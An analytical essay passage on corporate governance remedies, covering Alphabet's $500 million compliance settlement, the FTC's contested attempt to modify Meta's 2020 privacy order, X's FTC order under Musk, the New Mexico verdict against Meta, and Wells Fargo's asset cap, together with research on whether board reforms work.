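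A minimum has value only if spending would otherwise have fallen below it. At the 2024 rate, the project alone would cost $780 million over ten years, so a promise to spend $500 million would add nothing. But if there was a one-in-ten chance that deep cuts would have reduced the total to $300 million, the promise would add $200 million in that case, or $20 million on average. This is extra spending, so it benefits shareholders only if it prevents larger losses from fines and lawsuits.

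Despite the hearing, Scott+Scott told Lin in August that the commitment was nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. This compares ten years of spending with three. Alphabet promised $50 million a year, after spending an average of $43 million a year over those three years and $78 million in the latest one. The plaintiffs' expert, Evan Epstein, also ranked the deal as the second-largest derivative settlement on record, after a $735 million settlement over the pay of Tesla's directors. But Tesla's directors were returning money to their company, while Alphabet was promising to spend its own.

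Anyone negotiating a spending promise should first find out what the company spent on the same activities in each of the last few years, what it had budgeted for the next few, and how it will count the spending. Alphabet promised a system for counting the spending, but would build it only after the settlement.

### Why the judge approved it anyway

Lin also questioned how much credit the lawsuit deserved. Alphabet had introduced many of the internal reforms, including the chat policy, before it signed the settlement, and she thought the government investigations had probably caused them. Feldman replied that if judges gave no credit for early reforms, plaintiffs' lawyers would tell companies to delay them until a deal was signed. His concern was reasonable, but giving credit for early reforms could let lawyers collect fees for changes that regulators had forced.

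Feldman said the board committee, by contrast, was "a hundred percent this lawsuit", and that the two sides had fought harder over it than over the money. Both sides had a reason to say this because they wanted the deal approved, but the mediator also said in a declaration that the committee had taken more than a year to negotiate.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, gave Lin two reasons to value the committee. He said the audit committee had concentrated on financial figures, so it recorded reports of antitrust complaints in its minutes and nothing changed. Other problems never reached the board, because product teams made profitable deals without anyone senior asking whether they were legal. Lin found the second point especially helpful. She also liked that the members of the new executive council reported directly to Pichai and could raise an alarm.

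Both lawyers exaggerated how new the committee was. Feldman believed that Alphabet was the first technology company to give regulatory oversight to a separate board committee, and Coughlin said that none of the big technology companies, including Meta, had one. Microsoft had an antitrust compliance committee in 2002, and Meta had a privacy and product compliance committee until June 2025, when it disbanded the committee a month before the hearing. Alphabet's committee has a broader remit than either, but Lin could have asked what those two had achieved.

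Before the hearing, Lin (2025), in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, also asked how the reforms would address the concern "at the heart" of the complaint, that insiders had captured the board. At the hearing she said that the committee made some progress on this, and that it was hard to imagine a reform that would tackle the problem directly. There were precedents, though. The SEC had made Tesla add two directors, and the FTC had made it harder for Mark Zuckerberg to remove certain directors at Facebook, but the Alphabet settlement included neither kind of change.

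### The committee's first months

Lin gave final approval on September 30, 2025. Eslinger's *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask* (2025) reports that she awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they requested. In July she had warned them that she was reluctant to pay $80 million for reading documents from other people's cases. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that she entered the final judgment on October 22 and kept jurisdiction over how the parties carry out and enforce the settlement.

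The board adopted the committee's charter the same day. The charter, Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, requires the committee to meet at least four times a year, gives it full access to the company's records and staff, and lets it hire its own advisers. The committee may recommend executives for compliance jobs, but it cannot block their dismissal, which Microsoft's committee could do. The board can remove any member at any time.

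Ferguson chairs the committee, and its other members are Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The same three directors make up the audit committee, which Ferguson also chairs. Coughlin had argued that compliance needed its own committee because the audit committee was too busy with the accounts, and Alphabet responded by having the same directors meet separately on compliance. That may still help, since a separate agenda keeps compliance from being left until after the quarterly results. But it does not bring in anyone new, and Ferguson and Washington were both defendants in the suit.

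The risk and compliance committee existed for only ten weeks of 2025 and met once. The audit committee met thirteen times that year. The next proxy statement will probably include figures for 2026, which will be the first good evidence of how active the new committee is. In April 2026 the board opposed a shareholder proposal on board oversight of AI, arguing in part that existing committees already covered the legal, operational and reputational risks.

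### Meta's directors go to trial

The Delaware suit against Meta's directors and officers began in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The shareholders claimed that the defendants had knowingly let Facebook break the FTC's 2012 order. They wanted the defendants to repay the company more than $8 billion, including the $5 billion FTC penalty. They also accused Zuckerberg of selling shares while he knew about privacy problems that investors didn't know about. A 2021 version of the complaint alleged that the board had agreed to overpay the FTC so that the agency would not name Zuckerberg in its case.

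Few suits of this kind reach trial, but the Meta suit did on July 16, 2025, before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick. The two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified. By then Scott+Scott, which represented one of the investors, had taken part in numerous depositions and reviewed millions of pages of documents.

Meta's settlement was for $190 million, about 2% of what the shareholders had sought. That is much less than either of Alphabet's headline sums, but it was paid to the company, so valuing it doesn't require estimating what Meta would have spent anyway. The deal is not known to have led to any board change on the scale of Alphabet's new committee.

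The settlement also avoided a ruling on whether directors overseeing a company under a consent order had breached their duties. A ruling would have shown people drafting orders how much personal risk an order creates for directors who fail to enforce it.

### What directors gain, and who can enforce the reforms

Both Alphabet settlements gave the directors a broad release, which bars the company and any shareholder acting for it from suing them again over the facts in the complaints, even on claims unknown at the time. The 2025 release also covers their relatives, advisers and insurers. It does not bar claims over later conduct, claims to enforce the settlement, or a separate class action that investors had already filed. In exchange, the directors accepted more meetings and reports, and Alphabet agreed to pay for the reforms. These terms are good for directors, which helps to explain why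 boards agree to reforms that a judge might not be able to order after a trial.

The weak point of the 2025 settlement is enforcement. The two pension funds can take a breach to Judge Lin, but they have little reason to keep looking for breaches, since their lawyers have already been paid. Alphabet tracks the spending itself, and the terms that Scott+Scott described to the judge did not include an outside assessor like the one in Facebook's FTC order. Other shareholders can ask to inspect board records, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025.

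A judge could reduce the problem by holding back part of the lawyers' fee for two or three years, until the lawyers report whether the company has kept its promises. The settlement could also require the company to send the plaintiffs and the court an annual account of the committee's meetings, membership and spending. Neither measure would cost much compared with a $37 million fee.

One advantage of this route over an FTC order is that controlling shareholders are often defendants. Page and Brin, who together hold about half of Alphabet's votes, were parties to the 2025 settlement and received releases. The plaintiffs could have asked them to promise not to use their votes to remove members of the new committee, a promise the FTC never obtained from Zuckerberg. None of the terms Scott+Scott presented to the judge restricts how the founders vote.

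## Enforcing and changing an order: the FTC against Meta and X

Unlike the pension funds that settled with Alphabet, the FTC has staff to check whether companies obey its orders. But when it concluded in 2023 that Meta was breaking its privacy order, a dispute began over who had the power to change the order. Three and a half years later, nobody had ruled on whether Meta had broken the order.

### What a regulator can do

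A regulator that suspects a breach, or thinks an order is out of date, has four main options:

| Step | Who decides | What the regulator must show | What it can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and testimony | The agency, or a court if the company refuses | That its powers cover the request | Evidence |
| Sue for civil penalties | A federal court | A violation of a final order | Money and an injunction |
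| Seek contempt | The court that issued the order | A clear violation of that court's order | Fines or further directions until the company complies |
| Reopen the order | The agency, subject to appeal | Changed conditions or a public-interest reason | New terms |

Only a court can punish a company for breaking an FTC order. In the transcript of the FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing/Oral Argument* (2024), commissioner Andrew Ferguson asked Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, what the agency should do if it thought Meta had violated the order. Rouhandeh agreed that it could seek contempt or civil penalties, and that both require a judge. The FTC accepts this but says it can add terms to its own orders without going to court.

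The written procedure for reopening an order looks quick. The company has 30 days to answer a show-cause order, and the Commission may treat a failure to answer as consent. If the answer raises serious disputes about the facts, the Commission or an administrative judge hears evidence before the Commission decides. The same commissioners who make the accusation also judge it, which gives a company with a large legal budget a strong reason to challenge the procedure first.

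### The 2023 show-cause order

On May 3, 2023, the FTC issued its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, which all three sitting commissioners had voted for. The agency accused Meta of misleading users in two ways. Meta had promised in April 2018 that an app would stop receiving a user's private data if the user had not opened it for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. Meta had also told parents that children on Messenger Kids, an app for under-13s, could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

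The FTC's broadest allegation was that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme. It based this on the report by Protiviti, the outside assessor, on the programme's first six months. It listed weaknesses in ten areas, including privacy reviews, staff training and incident handling, and was most concerned about Meta's supervision of outside developers, which had led to the 2019 case. The public version leaves out most of the details, including the number of gaps. The FTC's staff, not Protiviti, concluded that the gaps posed "substantial risks to the public". Protiviti had found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place.

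Much of this evidence was old. Protiviti's report covered a period that had ended two years earlier, and the Messenger Kids errors had ended in July 2019. The release in the 2019 settlement covered most of the time when those errors occurred, so Meta would have had an obvious defence if the FTC had sued for penalties over them. The FTC could still cite the errors as a reason for new terms, which may be why it reopened the order instead of suing.

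### A pause on new products

The most drastic new term in the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* was a pause on launches. Meta could not introduce a new or modified product, service or feature unless the assessor's latest report found no material gaps in the privacy programme, or the assessor had confirmed to the FTC in writing that Meta had fixed every material gap. The exceptions covered security fixes, repairs to existing features and, with the assessor's approval, products meant only to protect privacy.

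The pause would have given the assessor a power over launches that even the privacy committee lacks.

Under the FTC's proposal, Meta could use data from users under 18 only for purposes such as running and securing its services, and not to target advertising or train algorithms or models. It would have to delete the data unless the user agreed, within six months of turning 18, to let Meta keep it. The FTC also wanted a map of the data Meta holds, as Megan Gray had recommended in 2018, and public versions of incident reports and certifications.

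The FTC proposed modest changes to the board. At least one member of the privacy committee would need recent experience of protecting privacy or civil liberties at a nonprofit, and the committee would report to the full board in writing every quarter. These terms might have brought in a more sceptical director, but they would not have closed the gaps in the committee's protection from Mark Zuckerberg's votes. The FTC also repeated the wrong section number for the charter amendment and added new errors when it renumbered the certification clause.

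### Meta's reply

A Meta spokesman called the proposal a "political stunt", according to JD Supra's *In this corner, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2023). Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023) reported the company's complaint that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to present newer findings. Meta filed a formal answer eleven months later, after several extensions (Meta, 2024).

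Meta argued that any large compliance programme will have gaps in its first six months, and that under the 2020 order the assessor was expected to find them. It hired two experts who agreed: Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor, and Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen for the Justice Department. Both thought counting gaps was a poor way to judge a programme. Meta added that the FTC had not identified any harm to users, and that the assessor had since confirmed that the company had dealt with all the original findings.

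According to Meta, most of the gaps were in procedures it had adopted voluntarily, because the assessor had measured the programme against best practice as well as the order. If that is right, many of the findings were not violations. Outsiders cannot check this, because the relevant passages are redacted. A drafter could prevent this argument by requiring the assessor to label each finding as a breach of a named clause or a recommendation.

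Meta's objections to the pause are its most persuasive. The proposed order did not define "material", and it gave the assessor no deadline to respond and Meta no way to appeal. A weakness at Instagram could have held up an unrelated feature on WhatsApp. Meta said that, taken literally, the clause would have stopped it from changing a font size. The exception for repairs would not have covered that change. Thompson also warned that employees would stop reporting problems if each report could freeze the company's products. A narrower clause could pause only the products that a gap affects, define a material gap, and give the assessor 30 days to decide whether Meta has fixed it.

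The limits on minors' data were only weakly connected to the alleged breaches. Messenger Kids carries no advertising, and Meta said the errors had affected about half of one percent of its users. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who had voted for the show-cause order, also questioned the connection.

On the question of its board, Meta quoted the FTC's 2019 majority, which had written that "we do not, and could not, allege and prove" that Facebook's board structure was illegal. For that reason, the majority thought a court would be unlikely to order governance changes. The 2023 findings did not criticise the board or its privacy committee either. An agency that may later want stronger board terms should investigate what the directors knew and did, and include the results in its findings.

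Meta had paid $5 billion for a settlement, and three years later a Commission with different members wanted about 800 changes, many of them similar to what the dissenters had sought in 2019. Finally, Meta warned that companies would stop settling if they expected this. The risk is real, but section 5(b) of the FTC Act was already law when Meta signed, and the agency must meet a legal standard and face an appeal before new terms become final.

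### Who may change the order

The jurisdictional dispute comes from how the parties structured the 2020 settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly signed a five-page court order that required Facebook to pay the penalty and to "consent to" a new FTC order. That FTC order, which contained all the terms on privacy and the board, was appended as Attachment A. Neither document specified whether Attachment A was part of the court's order.

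Instead of answering the show-cause order in 2023, Meta went back to Kelly, arguing that Attachment A was part of his order and that only he could change it. Kelly disagreed in November 2023. He wrote in the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he had ordered Facebook to consent to the new FTC order, but not to comply with its terms. He thought the FTC's separate vote to issue that order, with two commissioners dissenting, all but confirmed this. He therefore had no jurisdiction over the FTC's plans.

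Two days later Meta filed a new suit, arguing that the FTC's procedure violated the Constitution. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Randolph Moss refused in March 2024 to halt the procedure. He found that Meta had not shown irreparable harm and was unlikely to win on any of its constitutional claims. An appeals court also refused an injunction on March 29.

The FTC could now consider Meta's claim that section 5(b) does not apply to consent orders. Rouhandeh told the commissioners in November 2024 that the section covers only orders issued after a hearing, and that a consent order gets its authority from the company's consent. Ferguson replied that if the agency's consent orders did not come from section 5, he did not know why it had been issuing them. Lina Khan, then the chair, said there were thousands of them.

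The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued on January 10, 2025, rejected Meta's argument that the agency could not use section 5(b) to modify consent orders. The FTC noted that section 5(b) covers any order issued "under this section" and that another part of section 5 explicitly mentions consent orders. It also relied on the agreement Facebook signed in 2011, which allowed the agency to modify the resulting order like any other. Rouhandeh said the 2020 order had replaced the whole arrangement, but he could not point to a clause that cancelled the 2011 agreement. The FTC's position is stronger, because Meta's theory would let the agency penalise breaches of consent orders but not update them, and Congress is unlikely to have intended that.

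Ferguson, who was about to become chair, agreed that the FTC had the authority to modify Meta's 2020 settlement (Swift, 2025, *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*), but he joined only part of the decision's reasoning (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The commissioners did not decide whether Meta had broken the order or whether the new terms were justified.

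On May 16, 2025, Meta won its appeal against Kelly's 2023 ruling. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that Attachment A was part of the court order after all. They found the documents themselves unclear, because Attachment A had the FTC's heading and docket number but its first page stated that "this Court has jurisdiction over this matter". They therefore relied on the opinion Kelly wrote when he approved the settlement in 2020. In it, he had praised the court order for its precise obligations and deadlines, which appear only in Attachment A, and had warned Facebook that he could punish violations of those terms.

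They sent back to the district court the question of whether the FTC may change the terms on its own. Meta renewed its request there to stop the FTC. The government opposed it in April 2026, arguing that Meta had settled against "a statutory backdrop that allows the Commission to modify its own administrative order", as quoted in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). At a hearing on November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer again argued that the court has exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

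If Meta wins, the FTC will have to ask a judge for each change that Meta opposes. That is harder than approving the change by its own vote, given the limits on changing a decree over a party's objection. But Meta's success in the appeals court also has a downside for the company, because breaking the terms in Attachment A is contempt of court if they are part of a court order.

### What to write instead

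A drafter can prevent this dispute with a few sentences. If the agency is to keep control over changes to the terms, the court order should state that the attachment is not part of it, that the agency may modify the attachment under section 5(b) even if the company objects, and that the court keeps jurisdiction only over the payment and the duty to consent. If the drafter wants the terms to be enforceable through contempt, the court order should include them and state who may change them.

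Board terms are probably best split between a court order and the agency's order. The terms that create a committee, protect its members from removal and give it a right to information should rarely need updating, so they can go in the court order. Detailed rules about the privacy programme will date quickly, so they belong in the agency's order. The documents should also specify which one prevails if they conflict, and whether any earlier agreement survives.

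### Twitter's order after a change of owner

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle government claims that it had broken a 2011 FTC order by using phone numbers and email addresses, collected for account security, to target advertising. A new 20-year order required a privacy and security programme and regular outside assessments. Like many FTC data-security orders, it required the company to give its board the written programme, but it did not require a committee of independent directors.

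Five months later Elon Musk bought Twitter, dissolved its board and became its only director. Within two weeks he had laid off about half the staff, and the heads of security, privacy and compliance had resigned. The order required Twitter to maintain the programme but not to keep any independent directors, so a document meant to inform a group of directors would now go only to Musk.

The FTC demanded documents, questioned former employees and sought Musk's testimony. In February 2024 Khan reported the agency's findings to Congress. Musk had directed staff to give outside writers broad access to Twitter's internal systems, but longtime security employees had limited that access because they thought it could expose private data and violate the order. It is encouraging that the order restrained the new owner, but this depended on employees who knew about the order, were willing to refuse an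 instruction and still worked there.

X, as the company was now called, asked a federal court in California in July 2023 to end or change the order and to block Musk's deposition. It accused the FTC of harassment, as Musk had accused the SEC, and of pressing the company's assessor for negative findings. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied the request that November. He wrote that attaching the FTC order "does not mean that the Administrative Order became a Court order", a passage that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in Meta's case. The clause attaching the order was identical to the one in Facebook's settlement, which the appeals court in Washington later read the opposite way. That court's rulings do not bind judges in California, so the same wording may now give X and Meta different rights.

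Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. The order almost certainly still covers X's business, because FTC orders bind a company's successors and X itself went to court as the company bound by this order. It probably does not cover the rest of the group, because FTC orders usually extend to businesses that the respondent controls, not to its owners. As long as X is a separate subsidiary, xAI and SpaceX do not have to run a privacy programme for their own products just because they own it.

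If xAI or SpaceX absorbed X's business, the FTC could argue that the order binds that company as X's successor. Either company could also be liable if it knowingly helped X break the order, for example by taking users' data for AI training in a way that X had promised not to allow. No court appears to have ruled on either point. An order could avoid this uncertainty by forbidding a sale unless the buyer first agrees in writing to be bound, and by requiring a minimum number of independent directors whoever owns the company.

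### The government of the day

After the 2024 election, Insurance Journal (2024) reported that a Republican majority at the FTC could drop the effort to change Meta's order. Swift thought in January 2025 that any new sanctions on Meta could be years away. In April 2026, the government was still defending the FTC's power to reopen the order, but an agency may want to keep a power without wanting to use it for its previous leaders' purposes.

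Congress designed the FTC to change direction slowly. It has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no party may hold more than three. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these. Khan had already left, so nobody who had voted for the show-cause order remained.

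Slaughter sued, and lower courts ruled for her. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, with three justices dissenting. The President could then remove a commissioner over policy without waiting for the courts to decide whether the law allowed it. A commissioner who wants to enforce an order against a company the President favours, or to go easy on one the President dislikes, now has to consider the risk of being removed. Musk, for example, worked for the White House in early 2025 while the FTC was responsible for supervising X.

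The FTC was never fully independent on penalties, since the Attorney General normally brings those suits. The change matters more for decisions the Commission could previously make alone, such as opening an investigation, approving an assessor or reopening an order. A drafter should therefore avoid terms that work only if the agency makes a new decision. Meta's charter amendment is a good model in this respect because it applies whoever runs the FTC.

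## Judging whether a board-level order has worked

It helps to judge a board-level order by asking separately whether the required structure exists, whether it meets and receives information, whether it changes decisions, and whether harm falls. An order can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a clause in a company's charter can stay in force for 20 years without making anyone's data safer. There is less public evidence on the later tests than on the earlier ones.

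| Test | What could show it publicly | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The structure exists | Committee charters, proxy statements and stock-exchange filings | They show little about who has influence |
| It meets and receives information | Meeting counts and assessors' reports | Minutes are private, and regulators redact the reports |
| It changes decisions | A launch that directors delayed, altered or stopped | Companies rarely announce products they dropped |
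| Harm falls | Breaches, complaints, court findings and outside researchers' measurements | There is no comparison company |

Some of the secrecy is justified. Directors speak more freely when their minutes stay private, and an assessor's report may describe unfixed security holes. But secrecy can outlast these reasons. The bank HSBC settled a money-laundering case in 2012 and accepted an outside monitor. A judge later ordered the release of a redacted version of the monitor's report, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2017, and the report stayed sealed.

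Finding a comparison is harder, because there is no company identical to Facebook but without an order. Comparing Facebook with its own past does not work well either, because other things changed around the same time. The European Union's data-protection law took effect in 2018 and California's in 2020, and in 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask before tracking people. Regulators also tend to impose orders just after a scandal, when a company's conduct is at its worst and would probably improve anyway.

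Even a good count of incidents can mislead. A company that starts looking for misuse of data will find more of it, so a rise in reported incidents may mean that the order is working.

### Meta's record since 2020

Meta passes the test of structure. It formed the required committees and hired an assessor, and when it disbanded the privacy committee in 2025, it gave that committee's duties to another. It also does reasonably well on meetings and information. Meta's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2023) describes "numerous requests" from the FTC about the assessor's first report between August 2021 and May 2022, so at least one outside reader, the FTC, was using the information.

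Meta usually defends its record by citing money and staff. The 2023 memorandum mentions "billions of dollars" for the programmes the order required and for the assessor's work. By January 2025 Meta put its total privacy spending since 2019 at more than $8 billion, and it has said that the number of people working mainly on privacy grew from a few dozen in 2019 to more than 3,000. That spending was a little over 1% of its revenue from 2019 to 2024, which was about $690 billion. This is a serious effort, but Meta decides what counts as privacy spending, just as Alphabet decides what counts as compliance spending, and European law would have required some of it even without the FTC.

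In May 2025 Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including privacy reviews. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. According to the New York Times, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk-review organisation that October.

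Automation may well make the reviews more consistent, and a tired reviewer with a long queue is a weak safeguard. But few decisions are closer to the privacy committee's job than whether software should replace the people who review products. Meta has not said whether the directors questioned the plan, changed it or simply heard about it in a briefing.

Nobody outside Meta has identified a product that the committee stopped, delayed or altered. The best candidate for an effect of the wider order is Facebook's shutdown in November 2021 of the system that recognised people in photos. Facebook also said it would delete the face data of more than a billion users. The 2020 order had restricted new uses of that data without consent, but Facebook had also just agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under an Illinois law on biometric data. In announcing the shutdown, it cited wider public concern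 and unclear regulation and did not credit the committee.

There is also evidence against the order's effectiveness. In June 2025, European researchers showed that Meta's tracking code on websites had been passing browsing data to the Facebook and Instagram apps on Android phones. This let Meta connect visits to a person's account even if they had cleared their cookies or were browsing in private mode. The practice began in September 2024, more than four years after the order took effect, so Meta's privacy review either missed the technique or approved it. Meta stopped the practice around the time the researchers went public.

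Three months later Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that this broke the 2020 order, and that Meta had punished him for raising the problem. Meta denied the claims and said he had lost his job for poor performance. An allegation proves little, but a suit like this can bring out internal messages that show whether warnings reached the directors.

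### The New Mexico verdict and what it covers

In September 2026, a Santa Fe jury considered 29 of Facebook's statements and found that the company had wilfully deceived the public in 26 of them, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*. New Mexico had sued under its Unfair Practices Act in 2021. It was the only state to take its Cambridge Analytica claims to trial, since most others had released theirs for about $459 million in their August settlement with Meta.

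The jury counted 43.9 million violations by multiplying the number of statements by the size of their audiences. It counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, for each of 11 statements in major news outlets. It counted about 1.39 million, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020, for each of 15 statements in the company's own channels. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that on October 21 Judge Francis Mathew calculated the maximum penalty, at $5,000 a violation, as $219.5 billion and then reduced it to $25 billion. The reduced penalty is about $570 a violation and five times what Facebook agreed to pay in its 2019 settlement with the FTC. Meta expects to win on appeal.

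The size of the penalty does not measure how much harm Facebook did, because the state did not have to show that any particular person had seen or relied on a statement. Meta's lawyer, Matthew Nicholson, made this point in court, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). It is also unclear whether the penalty will deter much. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum moved its share price. Meta's shares were up 2% after the ruling.

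The verdict is much weaker evidence about the 2020 order than the headlines suggest. The 26 statements run from May 24, 2010 to August 18, 2021, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). The order took effect on April 27, 2020, so it was in force for less than 16 of those 135 months. At least the last statement came after the order, but Facebook published a post about vaccine misinformation that day, so the statement was probably about content moderation, which the order does not cover.

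The subject of each statement matters as much as its date. The jury considered users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and the company's response to Cambridge Analytica. Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, reports that the response to Cambridge Analytica accounted for more than 18.1 million of the violations. Facebook had promised that investigation in 2018, two years before the order. The verdict is therefore evidence against the privacy committee only where it concerns statements made on or after April 27, 2020 that were not about hate speech or misinformation, and there may be very few of those.

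The judge's findings are more useful as a description of the problem the order was meant to solve. Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it could not keep them. It had said it would tell users when apps misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. A committee that met an assessor in private might have heard about both failures.

Meta's lawyers made the opposite argument about the later years. *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Dane Butswinkas told jurors in closing that the company had improved its safeguards significantly since the state sued, and that the state had found only two data breaches in five years of looking. The small number of known breaches is weak evidence in Meta's favour, because outsiders learn of most breaches from the company or by luck. Facebook had known about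 one data harvest since 2015, but the press did not expose it in full until March 2018.

New Mexico has also asked for an independent monitor, but Mathew put off deciding until the two sides had filed more arguments. Unlike a trial about old statements, a monitor could examine what Meta does now.

### What studies of board reforms have found

We cannot separate an order's effects from everything else in a single case like Meta's, so studies of many companies are useful. Roberta Romano's *The Shareholder Suit* (1991) examined 535 public companies from the late 1960s to 1987 and found 139 shareholder suits. Most settled, but only about half of the settlements paid any money, and Romano thought most of the governance changes were cosmetic.

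Jessica Erickson's *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* (2010) covered every derivative suit filed in federal trial courts in the year starting July 2005, about 180. Most of the suits failed. The settlements at public companies usually included governance reforms, such as more independent directors, and often gave the company no money. Erickson noted that earlier research had found little connection between many of these reforms and company performance.

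Stephen Ferris and three co-authors were more positive in *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism* (2007). They studied the boards of companies sued between 1982 and 1999 and found that outside directors held a larger share of the seats after the suits. This shows that suits can change who sits on a board, which is the easiest of the four tests to pass, and it does not contradict Romano or Erickson. None of the three studies measured harm to customers.

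The best evidence on forced independence comes from general rules adopted after the Enron scandal, when American law and stock exchanges required fully independent audit committees and, at most companies, a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied and others had to add outsiders, so Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas could compare them in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). Adding outside directors improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the business, and hurt it where they could not. This is a strong argument for drafting orders with as much attention to the committee's access to information as to its membership.

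Research on companies with a controlling shareholder, such as Meta, is mixed. *Dominant Shareholders, Corporate Boards, and Corporate Value* (2008), by Jay Dahya, Orlin Dimitrov and John McConnell, covers 799 such companies in 22 countries. Companies with more directors unconnected to the dominant shareholder had higher market values, especially in countries that protected investors poorly. It is unclear whether those directors raised the values, because an honest controlling shareholder may be more willing to invite independent people onto the board. The effect is also likely to be smaller in the United States, which protects investors well by international standards.

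A veto for outside shareholders seems to have a clearer effect. In 2011 Israel gave minority shareholders the power to reject pay packages for controlling shareholders and their relatives. Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh found in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020) that the reform reduced this pay. Some of those affected quit or worked for free, apparently because they expected to lose the vote. This supports letting shareholders other than the founder decide whether a protected director may be removed, though they will defend their money more reliably than users' privacy.

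There is little evidence on whether corporate monitors work. In 2009 the U.S. Government Accountability Office reviewed the Justice Department's agreements to defer or drop prosecutions of companies. About a third of the agreements required a monitor. The office concluded that the department had no measures for judging whether the agreements worked. Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor, has since argued for public reporting of what monitorships achieve. Until regulators do that, researchers cannot compare monitors' results.

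### Wells Fargo and the cap on growth

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, issued a consent order against Wells Fargo. The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, largely to meet sales targets. The order required the bank to write and carry out plans for better board oversight and risk management, and to pay for an outside review. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year. Until the Fed was satisfied, the bank's total assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion.

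Managers first planned for the cap to last about a year. The Fed removed it on June 3, 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, and left other parts of the order in place.

On their own, the new directors achieved little at first. In March 2020, staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the board had repeatedly let managers submit deficient plans to regulators. Elizabeth Duke, the board's chair, and James Quigley, another director, resigned days before they were due to testify. The larger changes came under Charles Scharf, whom the board had hired from outside as chief executive in October 2019. By Scharf's account, the bank eventually had about 10,000 more people in risk and control work than in 2018 and spent $2.5 billion more a year on it.

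A rough calculation shows why a bank would spend that much. Bank of America's assets grew by 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's fell slightly. If Wells Fargo had grown at the same rate, it would have had about $860 billion more in assets. At a return of 1%, close to what it earned in 2024, that is more than $8 billion in extra profit a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the scandal might have slowed the bank's growth anyway. But even a tenth of that is over 40 times what the FTC could collect in a year for an empty committee seat.

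The cap therefore better explains the bank's persistence. It cost the bank more the longer the problems lasted, managers could not pay a lump sum to end it, and the Fed didn't have to go to court each time it found the work inadequate. The board terms still mattered, because they set out what the bank had to do to get the cap removed, and directors chose the chief executive who did it. The cap and the board terms took effect on the same day, and the bank was also working through about a dozen other enforcement orders, so no one can measure their effects separately. Meta spent billions on its programme without a cap, although it had just paid $5 billion and had good reason to fear the next penalty.

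The cap also did not protect customers quickly. In 2021 another regulator fined Wells Fargo $250 million, partly for failing to comply with an earlier order. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. Some of that mishandling happened while the cap was in force.

### Mostly paperwork, or quiet influence?

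The best argument that board-level orders are mostly paperwork is that everyone in the process has a reason to produce good records, while nobody gains much from stopping a profitable product. A director who attends every briefing and asks a question for the minutes is well protected if shareholders sue, and managers are safer if they can show that they disclosed a risk. Facebook's order is consistent with this view. It requires many documents but sets no limit on privacy risk, and after more than six years its committee is not publicly known to have overruled Mark Zuckerberg.

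The argument for unseen influence is that a good committee rarely has to overrule anyone. Suppose managers prepare 1,000 products a year and drop or change 30 of them to avoid having to explain them to the directors. The committee's record would show no vetoes, and the company would have no reason to announce those 30 decisions. A compliance officer whom managers cannot dismiss without the committee's agreement may also win arguments that directors never hear about.

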